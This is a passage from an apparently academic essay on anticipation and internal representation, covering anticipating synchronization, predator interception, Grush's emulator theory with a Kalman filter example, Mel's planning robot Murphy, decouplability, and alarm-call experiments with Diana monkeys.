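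Stepp and Turvey use the two methods to explain Dubois's terms. A fielder who predicts the landing point from a model shows weak anticipation, and one who moves to cancel the ball's optical acceleration shows strong anticipation. The terms do not describe how far ahead or how accurately a system anticipates. In the second case, the fielder's movements change what the fielder sees, which changes the next movements, so Stepp and Turvey treat fielder and ball as one system and credit the anticipation to the whole system. The fielder reacts to present input, and the catch results from how fielder and ball are connected.

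To show that this can happen more generally, they turn to *anticipating synchronization*, an effect that Voss described in 2000. In the version they consider most relevant to living things, a leader x drives a follower y:

dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = f(y) + k[x(t) − y(t − τ)]

Here f describes how each system would change by itself, k is the strength of the coupling and τ is a delay. The coupling changes the follower to reduce the difference between the leader's present state and the follower's own state a time τ ago. Delaying the follower's state, rather than the leader's as in the laser equations given earlier, suits animals better because their nerves and muscles are slow.

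Suppose the follower is already ahead by τ, so that y(t) = x(t + τ). Then y(t − τ) = x(t), the term in square brackets is zero, and the follower's equation becomes dy/dt = f(y). The leader's state satisfies the same equation at all times, so the follower stays ahead by τ.

The follower will only get into this position, and return to it after a disturbance, if the solution is stable. Let e(t) be the gap y(t) − x(t + τ). If f by itself neither widens nor narrows the gap, then

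de/dt = −k e(t − τ)

The gap closes only if kτ is positive and less than π/2, about 1.57. The coupling corrects the gap as it was a time τ earlier, so the follower overshoots if the correction is too strong. Ortiz del Campo, Galla and Toral (2026), in *Anticipated synchronization in systems with distributed delay*, studied two damped oscillators whose natural cycle lasts about 6.3 units of time. The follower ran ahead of the leader with an average delay of 0.8 units, but it fell out of sync at 1.1, and its swings grew without limit at 1.4. The paper also covers followers with a range of delays, as when signals take several routes. Such a follower usually can't match the leader's future exactly, but in simulations of chaotic systems it came close, with a lead near the average delay.

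Physical devices can do this too. Stepp and Turvey describe a 2001 experiment in which Sivaprakasam and colleagues built a pair of lasers to which the earlier equations apply. They recorded the receiver's intensity rising and falling before the transmitter's.

A follower can run only so far ahead. Stepp and Turvey expect the effect to break down once y(t) and y(t − τ) are no longer correlated, and *Anticipated synchronization in coupled complex Ginzburg-Landau systems* (2014) found that the longest possible lead is related to how long a signal continues to resemble its own past. A chain of followers can extend the lead, according to *Analytical Investigation of Anticipating Chaos Synchronization in Time-Delayed and Cascaded Systems*, though very long chains may become unstable. Strong anticipation of this kind therefore suits smooth or regular changes. Daylight is ideal, and Stepp and Turvey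 apply their account to daily rhythms. It is much harder to see how coupling could prepare a mouse for a cat that might come out from behind a shed at any moment.

Whether the follower lacks a model is also debatable. In the equations above, leader and follower share the function f, so the follower works in the same way as the leader, which is very close to what Craik meant by a model. Stepp and Turvey point out that the two need not match. In one of their simulations, a simple oscillator anticipated a chaotic system, but it made a large error when that system changed course abruptly, and they acknowledge that any mismatch makes anticipation less reliable. The coupling term also compares the leader's state with the state the follower reached τ earlier, much as one checks a forecast against the outcome, although Miłkowski denies that synchronization involves error correction. The fielder is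 a clearer example of anticipation without a model, because nothing in the rule for cancelling optical acceleration works like a ball in flight.

### Flies, dragonflies and trout

Predators face a harder version of the outfielder problem, since their targets can change course. If the direction from predator to prey stays constant while the distance between them shrinks, the two will collide. *Proportional navigation*, a rule that engineers use to guide missiles, exploits this fact. The pursuer turns whenever the line of sight to the target rotates:

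dγ/dt = N dλ/dt

Here γ is the pursuer's heading, λ is the direction of the line of sight and N is a constant. In an animal, each turn lags slightly behind the rotation of the line of sight that prompts it. *A Novel Interception Strategy in a Miniature Robber Fly* (Wardill, Fabian and colleagues, 2017) classes keeping the direction of the line of sight constant as a reactive strategy.

Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation*, tested the rule on the robber fly *Holcocephala fusca* and the killer fly *Coenosia attenuata*, which are 6 and 4 millimetres long. They filmed the flies at 1,000 frames per second as they chased beads moving in straight lines and targets moving erratically. They simulated each flight using the fly's recorded speed. A simulated fly that always turned towards the prey's current position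 ended up chasing it from behind, whereas the real flies steered ahead of it. Proportional navigation reproduced their paths well. For beads on straight paths, the simulated robber fly was on average 5.8 millimetres from the real one, and the simulated killer fly 3.9 millimetres.

The robber fly responds more strongly but more slowly than the killer fly, with an N of about 3 and a delay of about 28 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 and 18 milliseconds. The killer fly attacks from much closer, so its line of sight rotates about ten times as fast as the robber fly's when the target flies straight. When Fabian and colleagues gave the simulated killer fly the robber fly's settings, it turned too far and took a longer route. The same problem limits anticipating synchronization, where strong corrections based on old information lead to overshooting. The analysis included only attacks that ended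 in contact, so it can't show how the flies steer when they miss. For the successful attacks, though, the flies evidently don't need to predict the prey's path.

Dragonflies have provided the best-known evidence for internal models in insects. Leonardo, in *Guidance laws underlying prey capture in the dragonfly*, writes that earlier recordings by Robert Olberg had suggested a simple mechanism, in which the dragonfly keeps its prey steady on its eye. Mischiati, Leonardo and colleagues (2015) attached reflective markers to dragonflies and filmed them in an indoor arena as they hunted fruit flies or artificial prey on a wire. The University of Maryland's *Alumnus Matteo Mischiati is lead author of sensorimotor control study in Nature* reports that most of the dragonflies' manoeuvres did not follow a change in the prey's motion, and that when a dragonfly turned its body, its head turned in almost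 perfect synchrony to keep the prey's image in place, instead of waiting for the image to drift. Mischiati and colleagues concluded that dragonflies have models of their own bodies and of the prey's motion, and that these models guide most of their steering, while vision handles unexpected moves by the prey.

The head movements are the stronger evidence. They compensate for the body's turns within about 4 milliseconds, while a reaction to a turn by the prey takes about 50, so the dragonfly can't be waiting to see the effect of its own movement. An emulator, a process that predicts the sensory result of a motor command, would explain this. The body's manoeuvres are harder to interpret. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* notes that a dragonfly can reach its top speed only when flying forwards, so it has to turn early in the chase whatever its strategy, and that its paths fit several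 guidance rules equally well. Chance (2019), in *Strategies of dragonfly interception*, adds that dragonflies keep the direction to their prey constant only briefly before capture. That doesn't rule out a simple rule, because the killer fly also fails to keep the direction constant although proportional navigation explains its flight. Fabian and colleagues suggest that predators could combine the two mechanisms, using an internal model to keep the eyes on the prey and a reactive rule to steer the body.

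The best behavioural evidence for short forecasts of the target itself comes from rainbow trout. Martin, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey*, projected a moving dark spot above trout in a flow tank and made it swerve near the fish. The swerve matters because old information is almost as good as a forecast while a target moves smoothly. In 112 trials, the trout came within 1.5 centimetres of the spot about 92% of the time. Simulated fish using proportional navigation with the trout's 42-millisecond delay could not match this. They responded too weakly to the swerve when the gain, N, was low and overcorrected later when it was high.

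Martin and colleagues obtained a much better fit with a rule they call predictive pursuit. A simple pursuer with a delay of τ turns like this:

dh/dt = k[θ(t − τ) − h(t − τ)]

Here h is the fish's heading and θ is the direction of the target. Predictive pursuit replaces the delayed values of both with estimates of their present values. The fish extends the target's last seen motion in a straight line and separately predicts the effect of its own recent movements. Simulated fish that used this rule missed by about as much as the real ones. A rule that extrapolated only the rotation of the line of sight did worse, which suggests that trout forecast the target's motion and their own separately. But the forecast of the target extends only 42 milliseconds and may consist of little more than the target's last known position and velocity. The flies have shorter delays than the trout, which may be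 why they can do without a forecast.

### When the target disappears

All these animals can see their targets for most of the chase. Hiding the target would bring interception closer to the criterion, but after a short disappearance a pursuer may still succeed without any record of where the target is. The fielder in the derivation above runs at a constant speed, so if the ball vanished halfway, the fielder could keep running and still meet it. A robber fly that no longer detects any rotation should keep its heading, and will reach the prey if both were already on a collision course and the prey flies straight. A better test would hide the target while it follows a regular curve, so that the pursuer has to change course without seeing it.

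In the virtual reality experiment, the ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, about a third of a second, and the runners pressed a trigger when they thought it had come down to eye height. They could not have known when to press just by continuing to run. Their errors varied with gravity and ball size, and fitted a weight of about 50% on normal gravity, compared with the 19% that explained their running. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that people rely more on prior knowledge when they lack visual information. The trigger presses therefore offer some evidence of offline use. But the runners may have used something very simple, such as an estimate of the time left that they formed before the ball vanished and then counted down.

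Synchronized systems can also continue for a while without input. *Anticipatory synchronization with variable time delay and reset* (2008) describes a method in which the follower receives information about the leader only at intervals. Stepp and Turvey cut the coupling completely in a simulation by setting k to zero. The follower stayed ahead of the leader for a time that depended on how closely the two systems matched, then drifted away. They conclude that a single arrangement can explain anticipation both with and without contact, so persistence after contact ends does not prove that there is an internal model. But after the cut the follower's equation is just dy/dt = f(y), so it runs by itself and stays accurate only to the extent that it works like the leader. That is a good description of a model running offline, so the simulation arguably supports the view that long gaps require an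 internal model.

Recordings from dragonflies show what might bridge a shorter gap in sight of the target. Wiederman, Fabian and colleagues (2017), in *A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision*, held dragonflies in place and recorded from CSTMD1, a neuron that responds to small moving targets. They moved a black square across a screen for one second, then made it reappear at one of 100 positions. The neuron responded over 50% more strongly than usual when the square reappeared just ahead of its last position, and up to 50% less strongly when it reappeared elsewhere. If the square vanished for 300 milliseconds first, the region of stronger response spread forward to include the place it would have reached. In another experiment, the square moved at 40 degrees a second, so it would have travelled 12 degrees during a 300-millisecond gap and 20 degrees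 during a 500-millisecond gap. After each gap, responses rose at the position the square would have reached and faded at the position where it was last seen.

A lingering trace of the last input would have stayed where it was, so this is more than the brief memory that a reactive system may have. Like the methyl groups in *E. coli*, the neuron's raised sensitivity changes its response to later input, but unlike them it also shifts in a way that suits a target the animal can't see. It is a plausible vehicle for a representation of where the hidden target is now. An experimenter could test this by varying the target's speed and checking whether the region of raised sensitivity advances faster for faster targets. Wiederman and colleagues used much the same speed throughout, so a region that always spreads at one rate would fit their results too. They also did not test whether the dragonfly uses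 this sensitivity to steer, since their animals could not fly. Their longest gap was half a second.

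## Motor control and robots that run an internal model offline

Trout and dragonflies seem to predict the effects of their own movements because information about those movements reaches them late. People face longer delays. A person reaching for a glass senses the arm's position partly through *proprioception*, which relies on receptors in the muscles and tendons. According to *Computational Thinkers*, a set of lecture slides based on a 1999 paper by Andy Clark and the philosopher Rick Grush, the brain needs at least 200 to 500 milliseconds to use these signals, yet people appear to correct a reach within its first 70 milliseconds. An internal model that predicts the signals would explain these early corrections. If the brain can also run the model while the arm stays still, it can use an inner state offline, as the criterion for internal representation requires.

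### Why a reach needs a prediction

*The emulation theory of representation* (Grush, 2004) describes a long disagreement about how the brain controls a reach. On one view, the brain works out nearly the whole sequence of commands in advance and uses the senses only for small adjustments at the end. On the other, it keeps comparing the arm's position with the goal and issues whatever command reduces the difference, without an advance plan, much as Watt's governor controls the speed of an engine. The second method copes better with surprises but needs up-to-date information. With a proprioceptive delay of 200 milliseconds, a brain steering a hand at one metre per second would be relying on a position 20 centimetres behind the actual one.

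An *emulator*, or forward model, gets around the delay:

1. The brain's motor centres send a command to the muscles.
2. A copy of the command, called the *efference copy*, goes to the emulator.
3. The emulator combines the copy with its estimate of the arm's current state and predicts the sensory signals that the movement will produce.
4. The motor centres use the predicted signals to adjust the movement before the real ones arrive.
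5. When the real signals arrive, any difference between them and the prediction corrects the emulator's estimate.

An emulator could be a look-up table, which stores past commands with their results and finds the closest match. It could also be what Grush calls an articulated model, whose parts correspond to parts or properties of the body. For example, one group of neurons might fire faster as the elbow angle increases and excite another group that tracks the arm's inertia, because inertia increases with elbow angle in the real arm. Either kind has to keep changing as limbs grow and muscles become stronger or weaker.

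### Combining prediction and measurement

Predictions and senses both make errors. Engineers combine them with a *Kalman filter*, which Grush uses as his main illustration of an emulator. For a single quantity, such as the distance of a hand from the edge of a table, it works like this:

prediction = previous estimate + expected effect of the command

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

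K, the *gain*, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the previous estimate was 7 centimetres and the command should move the hand 3 centimetres, so the predicted position is 10 centimetres. The sensed position is 12 centimetres. With a gain of 0.25, the new estimate is 10 + 0.25 × (12 − 10) = 10.5 centimetres, and the next prediction starts from that estimate.

The best gain, K, depends on how reliable the prediction and the measurement are. If P is the variance of the prediction's errors and R is the variance of the measurement's errors, then K = P/(P + R), so a gain of 0.25 is best when R is three times P. A gain of 1 would set the estimate to the measured 12 centimetres, and a gain of 0 would leave it at the predicted 10 centimetres regardless of the measurement.

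Grush's main evidence that the brain does something similar is a 1995 experiment by Daniel Wolpert and colleagues. People moved a hand they couldn't see and then judged where it was. They overestimated how far it had gone, and their error grew with the duration of the movement up to about one second, then shrank for longer movements. Wolpert and colleagues argued that neither prediction nor sensation alone would produce this pattern. A Kalman filter, which combines the two, does produce it, because a small bias in the prediction builds up at first and the late sensory signals then begin to correct it.

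### From control to imagery

Grush thinks the brain can use the same emulator to imagine movements. For this, the gain must drop to zero, so that the senses no longer correct the estimate, and the motor centres must send commands to the emulator but not to the muscles. Suppose the estimate starts at 10.5 centimetres and the motor centres issue three commands that would each move the hand 3 centimetres. The estimate goes to 13.5, 16.5 and 19.5 centimetres while the hand stays still. If the model also includes a cup at 18 centimetres, the brain can find out that the movement would knock it over.

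Imagining a movement requires both suppressing the motor commands and setting the gain on sensory correction to zero. If the gain were zero but the commands still reached the muscles, the emulator would be tracking the real hand, as a navigator in fog works out a ship's position from its speed and heading. If the commands were suppressed but the gain stayed normal, sensory feedback would keep correcting the estimate toward the resting hand. In people the suppression is incomplete. A note in *The emulation theory of representation* mentions that heart rate and metabolic activity often rise when someone imagines moving, and that the muscles may be slightly active too.

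Imagined movements take about as long as real ones, and many of the brain's motor areas are active in both. But this would also be true if imagery were just activity in the motor centres, with no emulator. Grush says imagery would then be like a pilot moving hands and feet with neither a plane nor a flight simulator to turn the movements into instrument readings. As evidence for an emulator, he points to people who feel a phantom limb after an amputation. Those whose limb was paralysed for a while before the amputation usually can't move the phantom, while those whose limb wasn't paralysed first usually can. On Grush's account, the emulator comes to predict during the paralysis that commands won't move the limb. He acknowledges that paralysis does not always seem to have this result.

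It is less certain that the same emulator both guides movement and produces imagery. Gaveau, Desmurget and Baraduc, in a commentary on Grush, cite patients with parietal lobe damage who move normally but whose imagined movements have abnormal timing. Donchin and Raz, in another commentary, point out that a model that guides movement has to be fast but can be rough, while a model for imagery has to be accurate but need not be faster than the body. An animal could therefore be very good at predicting the effects of its own movements without having a model it could run offline. The dragonfly's quick head movements are good evidence only of the fast kind of model.

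### Murphy plans a reach

One network certainly does both jobs in Murphy, a robot that Bartlett Mel described in 1988. Murphy's arm has a shoulder, an elbow and a wrist, which all move in a single plane. The robot has to bring its hand to an object without touching any obstacles. A video camera films the arm and its surroundings and drives a grid of 64 by 64 units, each acting as one pixel of an image. Each unit also receives signals from its neighbours and a copy of the current motor command.

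At first Murphy finds its way by trial and error. Routes that look promising often turn out to be blocked, and the arm has to back up and try again. Meanwhile the units learn which image follows when a particular command is given a particular starting image. After enough practice, Murphy can plan a reach as follows:

1. It takes in a camera image of the arm, the object and the obstacles.
2. It disconnects the camera and the arm.
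3. It issues its usual motor commands, which now move only the image of the arm on the grid.
4. If the imagined arm hits an obstacle, it backs up and tries another route.
5. When it finds a clear route, it reconnects the arm and the camera and carries out the whole movement in one go.

In Kalman filter terms, Murphy's gain is 1 when the camera is on and 0 when it is off. Grush notes that Murphy never uses a gain between these values, although a prediction would help it interpret a poor camera image.

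Murphy's planning involves two kinds of absent target: the arm's later positions, which do not exist yet, and the obstacles, which exist but have no influence on the grid while the camera is off. If someone moved an obstacle then, the grid would be wrong and Murphy would carry out a bad plan. The method works because nothing in Murphy's surroundings moves unless Murphy moves it.

The grid models an image rather than the objects in it. It has no unit for the elbow, and a pixel that shows part of the hand at one moment may show an obstacle at the next. Grush contrasts this with a model of solid objects in the space around an organism. Such a model could include a predator behind a rock, which a model of the image would leave out because the image shows only the rock. The mouse whose cat has gone behind the shed would need a model of objects.

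Murphy also illustrates a difficulty for the evidential reading of the criterion. An onlooker would see it pause and then reach smoothly round the obstacles, but a robot that had stored a successful route for every familiar arrangement could do the same without predicting anything. To tell the two apart, the onlooker would have to test them on an arrangement new to both.

### Presentations, representations and minds

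In a 1997 paper, Grush gave separate names to the two functions of Murphy's grid. *Representation 1*, a set of lecture slides by Bechtel, summarises the distinction. A *presentation* carries information about its target through a continuing link, as the grid does while the camera is on. A *representation* is a model that a system uses offline to try out actions without suffering their consequences. Grush illustrated this with two chessboards. One tracks an actual game, so its pieces must match the position in it. On the other, Grush tries out moves that nobody has made. Only the second board is a representation in Grush's sense, because of how he uses it, even though the two could be physically identical.

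This is a constitutive claim, since it makes offline use part of what a representation is. Grush also used it to separate cognition from behaviour that is merely complex and adaptive. On his account, cognitive agents are those that can connect either to the real environment or to a model of it to work out what would happen if they acted. Clark and Grush took up the idea in 1999. Chemero and Eck's *An Exploration of Representational Complexity Via Coupled Oscillator Systems* quotes their definition, on which a creature has "full-blooded internal representations" if and only if it contains identifiable states whose role is to be "decouplable surrogates" for particular states of affairs. Clark and Grush regarded the emulator for reaching as a minimal case. Neither the governor nor a bacterium that only follows a gradient has such states.

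Bechtel, who finds representations even in the governor, doubts that the division should be so sharp. If a representation no longer receives information from its target, something else has to make it a model of this arm rather than another, and Grush can appeal only to how the system uses it. The slides suggest that representations may instead be presentations that a system has taken offline, in which case their earlier causal links would help settle what they are about. Murphy fits this suggestion well, because its imagined reach starts from a camera image and the grid learned how images change by following the same arm through the same camera.

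Pezzulo's definition of a true cognitive mind is more demanding. Such a mind must produce its representations of what does not yet exist from within, not as a consequence of current stimuli, and use them to choose and guide its actions towards a goal. Murphy partly meets this definition, because its own commands generate images of an arm in positions it has not yet reached. But the process starts from a camera image, and the goal is an object in that image. If Pezzulo's condition means only that stimuli must not drive each step, a grid of 4,096 units is enough for a true mind, which few people would accept. A stricter reading, under which nothing in view may prompt the plan, would exclude much ordinary human planning, such as choosing a way round a visible table.

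### Two cars with internal maps

Clark and Grush's term "decouplable" does not specify how much of a system has to lose contact with the target. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, distinguishes two grades of decouplability using imaginary self-driving cars. The first car has to get through an S-shaped track and contains a groove of the same shape. As the car moves forward, a rudder slides along the groove and turns the steering wheel, so the front wheels follow the track's bends. The groove is the representational vehicle, the track is the target and the steering wheel is the consumer. The track does not act on the groove or the steering wheel, although the car as a whole is on the track the entire time. This is *weak decouplability*, in which the vehicle and its consumer can work without causal contact with the target.

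The second car also contains a miniature of itself and a miniature track. Before it drives on the large track, it sends the small car round the small track with one groove after another, then makes itself a full-sized steering groove in the shape that worked best. This is an example of *strong decouplability*, in which the whole system can use the representation without causal contact with the target.

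Weak decouplability alone does not require much. A cake timer has it, because the cake has no effect on either the timer or the bell. Gładziejewski adds three more conditions:

- *Structural resemblance*: relations among the parts of the vehicle match relations among the parts of the target, and the vehicle's success depends on the match.
- *Action guidance*: a consumer uses the vehicle to fit the system's behaviour to the target.
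- *Error detection*: the system can register that an action based on the vehicle has failed.

Resemblance and guidance would not be enough for representation. A key opens a door only if its shape fits the lock, but nobody thinks the key represents the lock. The decoupling condition excludes it because it does nothing useful away from the lock. The car with the groove fails on error detection because it cannot detect that it has hit the side of the track.

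Gładziejewski wants to show that a part does the job of a representation, a requirement he takes from the philosopher William Ramsey. He offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient, not as a definition. He thinks people recognise representations by their similarity to typical examples, such as maps, and that anything which meets all four conditions is similar enough. A state that lacks one of the four could therefore still be a representation. He is not quite consistent about this, since he also calls weak decouplability a minimal condition, which sounds like a claim that it is necessary.

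He argues that Grush's emulators meet all four conditions. They mirror the body's behaviour, guide movement, can run offline, and compare their predictions with feedback. Murphy is a weaker case, because during a real reach its grid only follows the camera and makes no prediction that the camera could contradict.

### An emulator that never goes offline

Suppose an animal has an emulator like the one in the Kalman example but cannot set the gain to zero or hold back its motor commands. The emulator still mirrors the arm, guides the reach, and registers a 2-centimetre discrepancy when it predicts 10 centimetres and the senses indicate 12. The emulator seems to represent the arm, although the animal can never use it offline. If so, constitutive necessity is false.

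Clark had earlier described a real case of this kind in a 1997 book that Chemero and Eck discuss. Some neurons in a rat's parietal cortex carry information about the position of its head, and Clark saw no reason to think that they could work without a constant stream of signals from the body. He still found it useful to call them representations, so he rejected decoupling as a necessary condition for representation.

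One reply is that even an online emulator is briefly decoupled, because it guides the arm for about the first 200 milliseconds before any proprioceptive signal from the movement comes into use. That is decoupling by the definition used here, but it may not count as weak decouplability. Gładziejewski requires no causal connection between the consumer and the target, and the motor centres are moving the arm. Chemero and Eck reject the reply for a different reason, which is that the arm is "in no way absent" even though its signals may be late.

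*Computational Thinkers*, by contrast, allows that a state used only online can be a representation. Anyone who claims to have found one must show that the state stands in for its target and does not merely carry information about it. The emulator's estimate arguably passes this test, because the motor centres use it in place of a signal they don't yet have. The slides add that offline imagery and planning mark the divide that matters for cognition.

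Grush seems to have moved in the same direction. In his 2004 reply to his commentators, he lists several uses of an emulator, including overcoming delays, interpreting sensory signals and planning offline, and requires only that a system have some of them. He also holds that the nervous system represents because it uses emulators. These two claims imply that an emulator used only online represents the arm, although in 1997 he would have called its states presentations.

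In *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation*, Pezzulo argues that running a forward model offline makes its existing content available for more tasks. A forward model that predicts the weight of a cup during a lift already provides a procedural form of representation, which serves to control that action. Running the same model offline yields declarative knowledge, such as that the cup is heavy, which the person can use for other purposes, like choosing a paperweight.

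It seems better to say that an emulator can represent the arm even if the animal can't run it offline. Imagine two animals with identical emulators, but only one can take its emulator offline. During a reach, both emulators go through the same states and make the same errors, so it would be odd if only one of them represented the arm. The ability to go offline affects what the animal can do at other times. Someone could still hold that a state's possible uses are part of what makes it a representation, but then the difference between the two emulators would explain nothing about the reach.

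### What counts as absent

Chemero and Eck have a more general objection, which is that "decoupled" has no settled meaning. Haugeland's phrase "not reliably present" excludes only constant causal contact, in which the target is causing the state whenever the state occurs. That leaves three possibilities. The target may be absent because the system has misfired, the target may be present but out of touch for a moment, or the target may be absent while the system works properly. Chemero and Eck illustrate these, along with constant contact, by means of oscillators that could follow a rhythm:

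| Relation to the target | Oscillator | What it does without current input |
|---|---|---|
| Constant contact | A model neuron that fires in time with incoming pulses | Stops following the rhythm at once |
| Target present but briefly out of touch | The same kind of neuron with a time delay | Uses input from one cycle earlier to estimate the present |
| Target absent, system in error | A pendulum that the pulses push | Keeps swinging but drifts back to its own frequency |
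| Target absent, system working properly | An adaptive oscillator | Keeps the beat |

The adaptive oscillator jumps to the start of its cycle when it receives a loud enough sound, and gradually adjusts its frequency to the music. As it locks on to the beat, it responds to sound during a smaller and smaller part of each cycle, until most of the sound no longer affects it.

Chemero and Eck conclude that these devices differ only in how elaborate their coupling is, and that decoupling is the wrong criterion for representation. They prefer Chemero's definition, mentioned earlier, in which a representation has the function of adapting its consumer to the environment. Any of the four oscillators could then be a representation if it belonged to a system with parts whose function was to produce and use it.

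The adaptive oscillator is a problem for anyone who treats offline use as sufficient for cognition. If it controlled a tapping finger, the finger would keep tapping in time after the beat had stopped, which is strong decouplability in Gładziejewski's sense. But the oscillator can't compare courses of action, so it would fail Grush's 1997 test. "Offline" evidently covers both carrying on when input stops and trying out alternatives. A cyanobacterium's clock can only carry on without input, whereas Murphy can also try out alternatives.

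Chemero and Eck's argument is less convincing in treating adaptive oscillators as biologically implausible, and in concluding from this that a definition requiring absent targets would admit too little. A plain pendulum would also keep correct time in silence, for as long as it swung, if its own frequency happened to match the music. Natural selection has produced clocks of roughly this kind, with their own period of close to 24 hours.

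They also claim that an emulator is just an oscillator with a learned delay, but an emulator takes the motor command as an input and predicts its effect. A delayed oscillator could predict how a walking cat's legs will move, because they did nearly the same thing one cycle ago, but a reach to a new place has no earlier cycle to copy. An emulator can still predict that reach, which is how Murphy can plan a movement that its arm has never made.

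### Whether the mechanism matters

A delayed copy and a model of the arm might give the same prediction on a particular occasion. Calvo Garzón (2004), in *Issues of implementation matter for representation*, argues that how an emulator gets from commands to predictions determines whether Grush has a theory of representation or only one of "(mere) applied forces". This might matter because a look-up table and an articulated model could both predict that the hand will be at 10 centimetres, but only the articulated model has a part that corresponds to the elbow.

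Grush replies that the brain may contain many emulators, some articulated and some not, and that Calvo Garzón's argument creates a dilemma only if there is just one mechanism. Grush may well be right about the brain, but that doesn't settle whether a look-up table represents anything. In *Computational Thinkers*, a table is one acceptable way of filling an emulator's role. Gładziejewski's condition of structural resemblance favours the articulated model, though not decisively, because he requires only that some parts and relations match.

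A related objection is that an emulator is just another dynamical system, and that calling its states representations adds nothing to the equations. Van Gelder took this view of the governor. *Computational Thinkers* answers that, in simple simulated networks, the representational description explains the wiring. Once we know that a unit stands for the angle of the elbow, we can see why it connects to its neighbours as it does and what could replace it. This is a good answer for articulated models, but it is little help with a look-up table, which has no elbow unit whose connections need explaining. The answer therefore partly supports Calvo Garzón.

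Practice with an altered body could help to distinguish an articulated model from a look-up table. If an experimenter fixed a rod to someone's hand that extended their reach by 10 centimetres, an articulated model would need to change its value for arm length. A few practice movements should then improve predictions for movements in every direction. A look-up table would have to replace its entries one by one, so predictions should improve only for movements similar to those the person had practised.

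## Animals responding to a predator out of view

Murphy can plan a reach offline because it can disconnect its camera. Researchers can't disconnect a wild animal's senses, but they can take the target away and watch what the animal does next. Four well-known experiments, on monkeys, tits, orangutans and mice, tested whether animals act on information about something they can't perceive at the time. The experiments differ a good deal in how much the animals' surroundings could still guide them.

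### Cued and detached representations

Gärdenfors (1995), in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*, defines a representation as anything that adds information to what an animal's senses provide. On this view, a hunting snake may have no representation of a mouse. It uses sight or the mouse's body heat to strike, smell to track the wounded mouse, and touch to find its head. Even if the mouse dies in front of it, the snake follows the scent trail to the body. A cat, by contrast, combines its senses. It expects a mouse that disappears behind a curtain to come out the other side, and it waits outside a mouse hole when it can't sense the mouse.

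Gärdenfors then divides representations into two kinds. A *cued representation* stands for something present, or is at least triggered by something in a recent situation, as when a cat hears crunching in a closet and takes it for a mouse. A *detached representation* needs no such trigger. Gärdenfors's example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips its leaves and returns to fish for termites with it.

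The distinction between cued and detached representations differs from the one between online and offline use. A mouse that stays in its hole after watching a cat walk behind a shed is using an inner state offline, but the state is cued because the sight of the cat triggered it. Gärdenfors classes delayed responses in general as cued. An animal could therefore pass the usual test for internal representation, acting on a predator out of view, without having any detached representations. Gärdenfors accepts that detachment comes in degrees, and doesn't specify how recent the trigger must be for a representation to count as cued.

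All four experiments involve cued representations, if they involve representations at all, but some of the animals had less to go on than others:

| Animal | What was absent | What the animal could still perceive | Time since the last sign of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana monkeys | An eagle or a leopard | Nothing relevant, until the predator's own call | 5 minutes |
| Japanese tits | A snake | Snake alarm calls and a moving stick | None |
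| Orangutans | A model predator | The place where it had been | Up to about 18 minutes |
| Mice | A shelter | A threat overhead | Probably seconds to minutes |

Gärdenfors treats representations as theoretical terms, like forces in Newton's mechanics, which scientists introduce to predict and explain what they observe. By that standard, an experiment is evidence of a representation only if simpler states would not predict the same behaviour. These simpler states include lingering arousal, which makes an animal readier to react to anything, and a primed response, which an earlier event has made more or less likely. An animal may also have learned a link between two sounds without connecting either to a predator.

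### Monkeys that hear the alarm before the predator

Leopards and crowned eagles hunt the Diana monkeys of the Taï forest in Ivory Coast. Males give different alarm calls for eagles and leopards, and females answer with their own call for each predator, which sounds different from the male's. If a group hears the same predator twice from the same place, the females call a lot the first time and very little the second.

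Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999), in *Conceptual semantics in a nonhuman primate*, used this drop to find out what the monkeys learn from an alarm. They played a group one sound, waited through five minutes of silence, and played another. With an eagle's shrieks as the second sound, the conditions were:

- *Baseline*: eagle shrieks, then eagle shrieks.
- *Test*: a male's eagle alarm, then eagle shrieks.
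- *Control*: a male's leopard alarm, then eagle shrieks.

The females called little at the eagle shrieks in the baseline and test conditions and a lot in the control condition, and the results with leopard growls followed the same pattern. If they had only got used to particular sounds, the shrieks should have set them calling in the test condition, because a male's eagle alarm sounds quite unlike an eagle. *Linguistic prerequisites in the primate lineage* (Zuberbühler, 2005) concludes that the alarm gave the monkeys a mental representation of the type of predator, so they were not surprised to hear that predator a few minutes later.

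Zuberbühler, in *Interspecies semantic communication in two forest primates*, repeated the test with alarms from Campbell's monkeys, a species that often travels with Diana monkeys. Twelve Diana groups heard a Campbell's eagle alarm before eagle shrieks, and seven heard a Campbell's leopard alarm. The groups that had heard the eagle alarm gave fewer eagle alarms of their own (p < 0.05). When the Campbell's alarms were followed by leopard growls, the 11 groups that had heard the leopard alarm gave fewer leopard alarms than the 12 that had heard the eagle alarm (p < 0.03). Both tests were one-tailed, counting only differences in the predicted direction, and the eagle result would not have been significant in a two-tailed test. The effect is probably real, since it appears with both predators and with both species' alarms, but the samples are small.

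Lingering arousal doesn't explain the pattern, because a leopard alarm is also arousing but did not reduce the response to an eagle. Diana monkeys' calls also do not seem to depend on the degree of threat. Zuberbühler's 2005 chapter describes another experiment in which the type of predator determined which alarm the monkeys gave, regardless of the speaker's distance (25 or 75 metres) or height (near the ground or 30 metres up).

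A primed response is harder to exclude. Females that hear a male's eagle alarm give eagle alarms themselves, and giving an alarm call may make that call harder to elicit again for several minutes. In the control condition the females had given leopard alarms, so their eagle alarm would still have been easy to elicit. A state that only weakens one response temporarily would be more like the methyl groups in *E. coli* than a record of an eagle.

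*Causal cognition in a non-human primate* (Zuberbühler, 2000) gives evidence against this explanation. Crested guinea fowl, which live on the forest floor, give alarm calls to leopards and sometimes to people who chase them. Diana monkeys that heard only these calls responded as if to a leopard. But the monkeys respond to people, who hunt them with guns, by giving a few soft calls and then hiding in silence. Zuberbühler played groups of monkeys either human speech or leopard growls, then played guinea fowl alarms from the same place five minutes later.

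After human speech, only one of 15 groups gave leopard alarms to the guinea fowl, and the groups' overall rate of calling was lower than that of 12 groups that had heard growls. The monkeys had not used up their leopard alarms, since speech doesn't normally elicit them. Nor had the speech simply silenced them, because 14 groups that heard speech followed by growls still called strongly at the growls. Five groups that were used to researchers, and so had little reason to hide from people, also called little at the guinea fowl. (That comparison is weak because there were only five of them.)

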